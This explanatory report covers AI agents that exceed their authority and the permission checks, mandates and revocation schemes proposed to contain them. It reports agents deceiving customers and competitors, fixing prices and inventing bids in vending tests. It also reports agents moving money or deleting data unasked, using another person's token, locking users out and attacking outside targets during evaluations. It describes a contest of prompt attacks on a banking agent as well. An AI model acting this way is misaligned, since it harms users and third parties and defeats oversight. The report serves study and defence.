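### What carries over to AI agents

The booksellers' programs multiplied one number by another, and Power Peg followed instructions a programmer had written many years before, so neither case involved AI in the modern sense. A language model might have flagged a price of $1.7 million as absurd, which neither bookseller's program could do.

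However, a pricing loop can arise with any technique, as long as each program raises its price when the other does. Knight's missing check also had little to do with how the router chose its trades, but such a check is harder to build for an agent. A program filling a request for 1,000 shares can stop at 1,000, while an agent told to make a profit has no set number of discounts, refunds or contracts at which to stop.

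### Project Vend

Anthropic tried such an instruction on its Claude models in 2025. Together with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, it put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in June, covers roughly the first month, when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees.

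The programmer Simon Willison quotes part of Claudius's instructions in *Project Vend*. According to these, Claudius owned a vending machine, its task was to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The quoted passage includes a warning against excessively large orders but does not mention discounts.

Customers soon talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. An employee questioned the 25 per cent staff discount, since 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic reports that Claudius also quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost, and that the shop lost money.

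It is debatable whether Claudius had the authority to do this. It had permission to set prices, and an owner may give goods away, but its task was to make a profit. The instructions left the size of any discount to Claudius, which tended to agree with whoever was asking. Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, which was a different kind of failure. Nobody had authorised that, and a limit on discounts would not have prevented it.

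In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, described in a December 2025 report, the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 and opened branches in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and new instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts these procedures among its most effective changes.

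A second agent did less well. Anthropic appointed "Seymour Cash" as chief executive, and Cash announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items halved. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and it refused more than 100, which implies over 800 approvals. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A full refund on a $10 item costs the shop $10, compared with $2 for a 20 per cent discount.

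Even the fall in discounts is hard to credit to Cash alone, because Anthropic also improved the instructions and its employees were tiring of asking for deals. Some of the extra refunds may reflect higher sales. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its chief executive, and notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Voting among repeated answers had much the same weakness in the Beer Game experiments.

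Claudius could not pay for goods itself, and a human checked every purchase, but it could still make promises that required no immediate payment. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and the other agent, Cash, were ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If the market price rose above that, the shop would have to pay the customer the difference, which would come to $400 at a market price of $1.65 a pound. Cash cancelled the contract after another employee explained that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, which meant that no owner could have authorised it.

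On another occasion, an employee reported shoplifting, and Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that Claudius had no authorisation to employ anyone, it replied that the chief executive would have to approve. In both cases, an employee in the conversation happened to know the rule. A check at the point of payment would have come only after the shop had made a commitment.

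Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a more damaging trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where journalists tried to make the agent fail. The shop started with $1,000. The agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The trial is therefore better evidence of how the agent copes with manipulation than of how it handles ordinary trading.

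Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent, Luna, a shop in San Francisco, along with $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, which would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months if the rent came out of it. By September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast, judging by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which points to a report by the news site SFGate. The losses alone do not show that Luna exceeded its authority, because Andon Labs set up the shop to find out where such agents fail.

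### Vending-Bench and the newer models

Each version of the real shop had different customers, tools and instructions, so it is hard to tell how much the models themselves improved. Simulations make that comparison easier. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The agent's score is its final balance, averaged over five runs.

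| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

The first three figures are from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and the others are from Andon Labs' leaderboard in September 2026. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, earned more than four times as much as GPT-5.2. There is still a lot of room for improvement, as Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That figure is not the result of a person taking the test.

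Some of the gain comes from not being cheated. Futurism reports that an older model, GPT-5.1, paid one supplier before agreeing on what it was buying, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. But misconduct can also raise the score, which counts only money. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters", which left it with a higher final balance.

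A version of the test called Arena has several agents run competing machines in the same place. In it, Opus 4.6 persuaded a rival to fix the price of bottled water, which rose to $3. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied it. These agents agreed on a price, whereas the two booksellers' programs had only reacted to each other's prices. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal in many countries, so a real owner could not have authorised it, even by telling the agent to maximise profits.

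Later models have not improved steadily in this respect. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that this model fixed prices less often than its predecessors and that the testers found none of the deception they had seen earlier. The model also made less money. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called the next model, Claude Fable 5, a step back towards the earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 then made up bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

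*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same round of tests, proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Both trade publications give Opus 5's average balance in this competition as $11,182, but Andon Labs lists that figure on the leaderboard for the version without competitors, so the publications may have confused the two tests.

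In Project Vend, Claudius gave away money that its principal would have wanted to keep. In the simulations, newer models kept money they had promised to a customer or misled the businesses they dealt with. The two settings differ too much to attribute this change to the models alone. Project Vend's customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed pressing for bargains, while in the simulations the customers are imaginary and the only measure of success is the final balance. A model that treats the simulation as a game may also behave differently with real customers, and TechRepublic cautions that the result does not prove Opus 5 would act this way in a live business.

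A company that lets an agent handle refunds can still guard against the Snickers problem with the kind of comparison Knight lacked. At the end of each day, an ordinary program can compare the refunds the agent promised with those it paid and report any difference. This check would not detect a price agreement. Someone would have to read the agent's emails to competitors to find one.

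## Agents that go beyond the task they were given

Anthropic's shopkeeping agent had such a broad task that it was often hard to tell whether a discount or a contract fell outside it. Most people give agents narrower tasks, such as buying a kettle or checking a month's invoices. An agent can still go beyond a narrow task, usually because the request doesn't specify how to do it and the agent's login allows far more than the task needs.

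### From a kettle to a bank transfer

A hypothetical customer, Nadia, tells her shopping agent to get her a £45 kettle before the sale ends tonight. A month earlier, she gave the same agent her online banking login so it could categorise her spending.

The agent plans how to carry out Nadia's request: find the kettle, put it in the basket, pay and confirm the delivery date. It chooses a tool for each step and fills the basket through a web browser. Then the shop declines her card because her current account holds only £12. Nadia didn't say what to do if the payment failed, so the agent looks for another way to finish the job. Her banking login also gives access to her savings. The agent moves £50 from her savings to her current account, pays for the kettle and reports that it will arrive on Thursday.

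The bank's computers accept the transfer because the login permits it. Nadia meant the login only for reading, but no setting enforced that. The agent also decides what to report afterwards, as Mittal, Neville and colleagues point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), so it may tell Nadia about the kettle but not the transfer. If her savings account pays a bonus only in months without withdrawals, she may first notice the transfer when the bonus doesn't arrive.

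The agent's authority is debatable. The assistant who paid extra for a courier probably had the authority to do so, although nobody had mentioned couriers. But that assistant could not ask the employer, whereas Nadia had her phone with her, and the errand did not involve her savings. A sensible human helper would probably have messaged her first.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) locates the difficulty at the moment an agent calls a tool. The person who made the request, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the login and the service that carries out the action may all be separate. Nadia's bank can confirm that the login is genuine, but it can't check the transfer against her request because it never saw the request.

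Such moments are becoming more common. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol. A growing share of these tools take actions.

### The confused deputy

Nadia gave her agent a permission for one purpose, and the agent used it for another of her purposes. In the related confused deputy problem, a program uses one party's authority to carry out another party's request.

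Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) introduced the term "confused deputy" with the story of a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. The computer's operator had let the compiler write to a protected folder, which held the compiler's usage statistics and the customers' billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records told the compiler to save its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had no way to separate the permission it got from the operator from the instruction it got from the user.

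An office agent can make the same mistake even when no one means harm. Suppose a company connects an assistant to its whole payroll so that managers can plan their budgets. A trainee, who cannot open the payroll file herself, asks the assistant whether her pay is typical for her team, and it lists her colleagues' salaries. The assistant was allowed to read the file for a manager, but it should not have given the trainee information she had no right to see.

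With language models, the request can even come from something the agent reads. Surapani and colleagues observe that an agent looks up information in an email inbox, where strangers can also leave instructions. If the agent treats a stranger's instruction as though its user had written it, the stranger is in effect using the user's authority.

### How a read-only task loses its restriction

Many agents split large jobs among other agents, called sub-agents. Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to check September's invoices for duplicates without changing anything. The agent tells a sub-agent to "find and resolve duplicate invoices for September" and gives it the manager's login, which allows it to edit records. The sub-agent finds 14 pairs and deletes one invoice from each, including three pairs that were for separate deliveries with the same price.

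The sub-agent followed its instruction, and the first agent never edited a record. The restriction existed only as a phrase in the manager's request, and the first agent left it out when summarising the task. A login that could only read invoices would have made the omission harmless.

According to Surapani and colleagues, authority in a well-built system can only stay the same or shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. In the invoice example, it grew from reading to editing. They warn that sub-agents may have their own instructions, memories and logins, which create more chances for authority to drift.

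The risk increases with the number of handovers. In a hypothetical case where each handover preserved the restriction 95 per cent of the time, the restriction would remain after five handovers in only about 77 per cent of tasks.

### What users complain about

American Banker's *AI agents are going rogue. Here's what banks can do about it* mentions a Meta executive who discovered that her agent, OpenClaw, was deleting her email inbox. Mittal and colleagues, a team from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, searched more widely for accounts of agents exceeding their task, collecting 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI.

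The researchers read some of the posts to draw up a list of failure types, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to extend the list and classify the whole collection. They counted cases where an agent handled its task in a way the user had not expected, such as making changes outside the task. They left out cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task, such as solving a coding problem. The model identified 4,367 posts that described at least one failure, and 6,623 instances of failure in total. The table gives the three most common types and five that concern the limits of an agent's role.

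| What the agent did | Instances | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed course | 763 | 11.5% |
| Widened the task unasked | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Got round a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asked needlessly | 81 | 1.2% |
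| Used sub-agents needlessly or gave them too much permission | 42 | 0.6% |

Users complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask as about agents that asked needlessly. These percentages are shares of reported failures, not of tasks, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question.

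Suppose that in 10,000 tasks, agents ask 1,000 needless questions and go beyond the task 20 times. If users post on Reddit about one in 500 of the needless questions and one in four of the times an agent goes beyond the task, there will be two posts about needless questions and five about agents going beyond the task. Someone reading those posts would think that going beyond the task was the more common failure, although needless questions were 50 times as common.

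The figure of 4,367 out of 163,487, or 2.7 per cent, is not a failure rate either, because many posts do not describe a particular task and one post may draw on months of use. Programmers are also over-represented in the communities. The researchers set the classifier to avoid false alarms, which made it miss more failures. On 95 posts that two of them labelled by hand, its labels were right 95 per cent of the time on average, but it found only 66 per cent of the failures. They intended the collection to show the range of failures, not how often each one occurs.

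To learn more about how often failures happen and how severe they are, the team surveyed 73 experienced agent users in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios about five types of failure and reported whether they had experienced each type. The ranking of failures by how many participants had experienced them had almost no relation to the ranking on Reddit (the correlation was 0.03, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

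Participants also tended to judge more severe failures harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing across the 23 types. They gave an agent that bypasses a security control an average severity of 4.24 out of 5, compared with 1.93 for one that asks needlessly. Taking consequential steps without asking and giving sub-agents excessive permissions were among the failures rated both severe and hard to notice. Nadia's transfer would be easy to miss because the kettle arrives and she has no reason to look.

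These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type. People who had experienced a failure tended to find it less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the pattern. But people can report only the failures they have noticed. Five of 17 participants said one of their agents had bypassed a security control, and the same may have happened to some of the other 12 without their knowing.

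Changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term remedy, making up 36 per cent of those proposed. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more inclined to restrict the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one relied more on instructions and on checking the work. Rewriting an instruction takes less effort than setting up a login with fewer permissions, but an instruction is also the type of limit that disappeared in the invoice example.

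### Outside agents in American bank accounts

The same problem became a public dispute between banks and technology companies in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its personal assistant Muse in September. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) explains that Muse can connect to a customer's bank data through Plaid, a data-sharing service, to analyse their spending. Other customers gave an agent their username and password, although most banks' rules require people to log in themselves.

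Several banks had restricted outside AI agents by mid-October. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* and *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* describe measures that differ from firm to firm.

| Firm | Reported position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents while it builds its own protective tools |
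| Citi | Bars agents from logging in or making transactions, but allows read-only access through certain approved providers |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits and wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks agents, including Muse, and is developing a connection that cannot move money |

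On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that large banks were detecting unapproved agents inside customers' accounts. Her unnamed sources said that customers had generally supplied the logins, and that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said the agents had not hacked or emptied accounts and had mostly followed their users' instructions, though without the bank's permission. In one example of unapproved behaviour, an agent rang a bank with a complaint before consulting the account holder.

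Reuters published its own report the same day, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*. Nair, Basil and colleagues had two sources for the blocking, but attributed the claim about agents acting independently to Axios. A person in the industry told them that banks typically flag and block transactions by agents using a customer's login, and that such transactions cannot be deemed unauthorised if the customer shared the login.

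A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", and a source told Reuters that the bank had seen no unauthorised agents either. Axios did not name the banks that had seen agents act independently, so its report and Morgan Stanley's denial may both be correct.

Part of the disagreement arises because "unauthorised" can mean without the customer's authority or without the bank's consent. An agent that logs in with a shared password to add up its user's grocery spending has the customer's authority but not the bank's consent. If an agent moves the customer's savings without being asked, it exceeds the customer's authority, even if the bank approved the connection. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, drew a similar distinction in reply to Axios, writing that most of the activity it described came from agents their users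 had authorised and was "in no way cyberattacks".

One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart or to know whether an agent had a customer's approval. Banks built their fraud and identity checks for people, according to panellists in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, and an agent may use the customer's real login.

The evidence for unapproved access is much stronger than the evidence that agents ignored their users, which relies on anonymous sources and very few described cases. The number of access attempts may also be small. Schwab's chief executive put the blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reported no confirmed cases of customers losing money through the activity.

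Banks also have a commercial reason to restrict agents. The Paypers cites a warning from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that assistants could move idle cash from current accounts, which pay an average of 0.1 per cent in the US, into accounts that pay 3.3 to 5 per cent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3 per cent on them would cost about $47 billion a year. The banks' concern about unwanted transfers can still be sincere, but they would have a motive to limit agents to read-only access even if every agent followed its instructions perfectly. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that several banks have since added warnings that customers are responsible for what their agents do.

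### Amazon's coding tools

Banks can refuse an outsider's agent, but staff inside a company often give an agent their own access to get work done quickly. Amazon's engineers did this, and Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what happened next.

The newspaper's account, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, relies on four unnamed people. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let a coding agent called Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided it was best to delete the environment the system ran in and rebuild it. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also described a second incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer.

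Amazon attributes the December interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not to AI. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had wider permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless someone changes that setting.

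Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the alleged deletion, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

In both accounts, permissions were too broad. The Financial Times adds that staff treated the tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same access. It also reports that the engineers in both incidents did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems.

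A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says. But an engineer might have hesitated before deleting a system in use, so the agent's choice may still have been a cause. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and one or two incidents are too few to show whether they are. It is also unclear whether Kiro exceeded its instructions. If the engineers told it to fix a problem and let it choose how, they gave it authority in vague terms.

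In March 2026, Amazon rejected another Financial Times report, this one about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that AI was not the cause, and that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake affect more than it should have. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates Amazon's two statements to about 20 February and 11 March.

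People can also skip review when the rules require it. TechTarget cites a survey by SonarSource, which sells a tool for checking code. Of the 1,100 developers surveyed, 96 per cent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project.

### Protective action without a request

Kiro's reported deletion was an attempt to finish its task, but in some tests an agent has acted against the people who gave it the task.

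*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Anthropic's report on the two models' abilities and testing, describes an agent going beyond its task. Testers placed Claude Opus 4 in scenarios where its users were committing serious wrongdoing, let it run commands on a computer and told it something like "take initiative". The model frequently locked users out of systems or sent evidence to journalists and the police. Earlier models had done similar things less readily. Anthropic advised caution with instructions that invite bold action in situations that could look unethical.

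These scenarios combined wide access, strong evidence of wrongdoing and encouragement to act, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would lock out an ordinary user. They do show how broadly a model can interpret a vague instruction. Locking someone out resembles a bank freezing an account, but a bank can cite a contract or a statute as its authority, and the agent had only been told to "take initiative".

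There is a case for letting an agent intervene. An employee who discovers that a company is faking safety data may be right to report it, and an agent that processes the company's records may see the evidence first. But the agent can judge only from the files and messages it can access, and someone could plant false ones.

Serious wrongdoing is also rare, so agents that intervened could lock out far more innocent users than guilty ones, just as most of the payments a fraud filter flags can be legitimate. An agent can avoid most of this harm by declining to continue and telling the user why. Stopping halfway through a payroll run can still do damage, but it leaves the user in control.

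### Testing whether agents stay within scope

Developers' more recent system cards cover less dramatic breaches. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gives examples from the company's own staff. In one, the model needed access to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. It found an access token, which works like a password, and used it without asking, though it knew the token belonged to someone else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, from the same month, includes a test of whether the coding model avoids destroying data, such as edits a user makes while the agent is working.

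Outsiders have measured more serious breaches. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber-misuse filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These were simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach their targets through software or suppliers the targets depend on.

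The two percentages come from one set of scenarios run without the usual filters, so they are not rates for the product customers use. They also count only completed attacks, so the older model could have got the lower score by trying as often and failing more, without being any better at staying within its task.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The agents were still trying to do well on their assigned task, as Nadia's agent was when it moved her savings, but they attacked a company that had no part in the test.

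Ordinary office work is harder to test because somebody has to decide what the user would have wanted. Mittal and colleagues surveyed research on their 23 failure types and found 214 benchmarks, surveys, workshops and similar contributions, of which only 20 dealt with agents that act for a user and are judged against that user's expectations. A good test also has to penalise needless questions, or an agent could get a perfect score by asking before every step.

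Developers have begun to make staying within scope a condition for release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model reportedly fell short in internal alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. One problem was that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. How serious this is depends on how often it happens and how widely customers use the model. If an agent exceeded its scope in one task in 1,000, a company that gave it 50,000 tasks a day would have about 50 breaches to find and correct every day.

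## Permissions, mandates and human approval before the action

A company can prevent many unauthorized actions by having ordinary software check each action the agent proposes against a written record of what it is allowed to do. The record has to be more exact than the instructions most firms give their staff, because such software can compare only numbers, names and dates.

### An authority table for a purchasing agent

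Suppose the factory whose program wrongly ordered $60,000 worth of brake discs now uses an agent instead, and its finance director signs this table.

| Action | Ceiling | Counterparties | Expiry | Who approves above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order parts on the stock list | $2,000 an order and $6,000 a week | Three named suppliers | 31 December | Parts manager up to $10,000 an order, then finance director |
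| Cancel an order | Orders the agent placed, before dispatch | The same suppliers | 31 December | Parts manager |
| Pay a deposit | $0 | The same suppliers | 31 December | Finance director |

The software refuses anything the table does not cover. One Tuesday in October, the agent makes three requests.

An AI system asks to order $1,400 worth of brake pads from a listed supplier. It has already spent $3,100 that week, so the new total would be $4,500. The order is within both the per-order and weekly spending limits, so it goes out without anyone's approval.

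The agent then asks to order $60,000 worth of brake discs because the stock count is wrong again. The software holds the order and sends it to the finance director because the sum is over the parts manager's limit too. The director now has a reason to ring the storeman, who may find the pallet that nobody scanned.

Later the agent asks to buy $900 worth of oil filters from a supplier that charges 15 per cent less than the others but is not on the list. The software blocks the purchase. The agent can buy from a listed supplier, or the parts manager can ask the finance director to add the new one.

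Without the weekly ceiling, the agent could split the $60,000 purchase into 30 orders of $2,000. The ceiling limits it to three such orders a week. The factory also has to specify what the figures cover, such as whether $2,000 includes delivery and tax. An entry like "a reasonable price" would let the agent decide what counts as reasonable.

Even a correct table can fail if its limits don't reach the system that has to enforce them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the agent's credential grants only a general permission to send mail. If the agent addresses the summary to Bob, the mail service can confirm that the credential is genuine and will still deliver it. The factory would have the same problem if it gave its agent an ordinary login to a supplier's website, because the supplier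 doesn't know about the weekly ceiling. The factory therefore has to check each order against the ceiling before sending it.

### A check before each action

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes a check of this kind, called the Open Agent Passport. The "passport" is a signed record of the actions an agent may take and the limits on them. When the model asks to use a tool, the software around the model pauses the request and goes through these steps:

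1. It checks that the passport is active, and refuses the request if someone has suspended it or it has expired.
2. It checks that the passport lists this type of action.
3. It looks up the rules for that action, and refuses if there are none.
4. It checks that the agent's identity meets the standard of proof those rules require.
5. It compares the details of the request, such as the amount, with each rule, and refuses if any rule forbids it.
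6. It sends the request to a person if the passport requires approval.
7. Otherwise it lets the action go ahead.

The software signs a record of every decision. These steps use no language model, so the same request always gets the same answer, and an attacker who has manipulated a model into attempting a transfer still has to get past the rules. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network time. If the checking service fails, the software refuses the action by default.

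A common alternative is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach. This contains damage from malicious code, but it does not enforce business limits. In Uchibeke's example, an agent with a $100 limit makes a $500 charge. The sandbox lets the charge through because the agent is allowed to use that network connection.

Uchibeke tested the check in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The easiest level had a loose policy that allowed any recipient and set high limits, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 per cent) succeeded. The model declined to request a transfer in 202 attempts, and the check allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it. The other seven successes came before the check was fully in place. At the hardest level, which carried a $5,000 prize, none of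 879 attempts succeeded.

The contrast between 74.6 per cent and zero is less impressive than it looks. Uchibeke writes in one passage that the strict policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, but in another that it permitted transfers to listed recipients. If the agent could not pay anyone, a result of zero would be expected. The result suggests that the software enforced its rules and that no participant found a way round them. But the paper does not report how many legitimate payments a strict policy would block, which any business would need to know. The participants also chose their own levels, and Uchibeke founded the company that makes the software. Uchibeke cites tests of PCAS, a similar system by another team, in which compliance with policies rose from 48 to 93 per cent.

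The contest also shows how much depends on the table. The same software with a loose policy allowed almost everything.

At the factory, an agent could still reach a forbidden total through many small transfers, because the tested version checks each request separately. A draft of the next version keeps running totals. The specification also includes a step that sends a request to a person, but Uchibeke's reference software does not yet implement it, so companies have to build it themselves.

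### Why a permission needs checking again

A permission that is valid at the start of a task can be wrong an hour later. After buying the brake pads, the factory's agent has $1,500 of its weekly allowance left. Suppose it starts two sub-agents, and each checks the balance, sees $1,500 and orders $1,200 of parts. Neither exceeds the limit it can see, but together they overspend by $900. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang describe checking the balance and reserving the money in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The slower sub-agent would then find only $300 left.

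Retries cause similar trouble. If a supplier's website stops responding after the agent submits an order, the agent cannot tell whether the order went through. Programmers usually solve this by giving the order a reference number, so that the supplier can recognise a repeat and ignore it. This works when an ordinary program resends exactly the same order, but an agent may instead split the order or try another supplier, and the new orders no longer match the old number. The factory should therefore count the money for the uncertain order as spent until the supplier confirms what happened.

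Circumstances can also end a permission early. Many websites let other programs act for a user through OAuth, a standard that gives the program a token, which works like a limited pass. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that a token's contents are fixed once the website issues it. They propose attaching conditions to the delegation and checking them at every action. An employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent is inside the company's network. For agents that run every day or week, Kaul and colleagues propose a standing delegation that the owner can withdraw. The agent would fetch the owner's current rules as it works.

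The effect of withdrawing an agent's authority depends on how far the action has gone. If the finance director withdraws it, the software can block an order that has not yet been sent. If the order has already reached the supplier, someone has to ask the supplier to cancel it. If the agent has sent a confidential price list to a competitor, no one can undo the disclosure.

### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

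Suppose the purchasing agent starts three sub-agents at 9 a.m. and gives each a token that lasts until 6 p.m. At 10 a.m., the parts manager realises that the stock count is wrong and stops the purchasing agent. The sub-agents are separate programs with valid tokens, so they can keep ordering parts for another eight hours. The purchasing agent is no longer running to collect their results, so the manager may not learn about the orders until the suppliers' invoices arrive.

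Sub-agents left running like this are called orphans. The most reliable remedy is to make their permission depend on the supervisor's, so that withdrawing the supervisor's permission also withdraws theirs. MiniScope, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, similarly cancels every token that depends on an authorisation when the user withdraws it.

Shorter-lived tokens also help. If each token lasted ten minutes and sub-agents could renew it only while their supervisor was running, a sub-agent would stop within ten minutes of losing its supervisor. But every sub-agent would have to renew its token every ten minutes, and if the renewal service failed, legitimate work would stop too.

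If the factory cut off everything the purchasing agent had started, the sales department could lose a sub-agent that it also uses to translate letters. VERA, another system in the survey, keeps a shared agent's access active as long as somebody else's valid authorisation still supports it. The factory would then have to remove the sub-agent's permission to buy while keeping its permission to translate.

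### What a payment mandate proves

The factory owns both the table and the software that checks it, but a shopper doesn't control the shop, the bank or the company that runs her agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make the general point that as agents deal with more outside organisations, more of the necessary controls move beyond the reach of the organisation that deployed them.

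A mandate is a signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy, pay or do, and one company can pass it to another. The best-known scheme is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google has donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the release of version 0.2 to 28 April 2026, and that still appears to be the current version.

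Nadia, the customer who wanted a £45 kettle, can illustrate how it works. Under the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop prepares a checkout listing the kettle and its price, and signs it digitally. A digital signature lets others detect any later change and see whose key made the signature. Nadia then sees the purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen whose software must not rely on a language model, and approves it. Her approval produces two signed mandates:

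- The checkout mandate covers what she is buying, and goes to the shop.
- The payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card. It goes to the credential provider, which supplies the payment details for the purchase and may be her bank or a digital wallet.

Both mandates contain a code calculated from the shop's checkout, so a thief could not attach Nadia's payment to a different basket.

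If Nadia wants the agent to buy the kettle while she is asleep, she signs "open" mandates instead. These set limits, such as one of two kettles, from either of two shops, for no more than £50. They also name the agent's own key. When the agent finds a suitable kettle, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase, and the shop and the credential provider check them against Nadia's limits. If the shop cannot tell whether the purchase is within those limits, it can ask for Nadia to come back and confirm it.

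| | Can verify | Cannot verify from its own mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | The basket is the one it offered, and the kettle and the shop are on Nadia's list | Whether the payment fits her budget |
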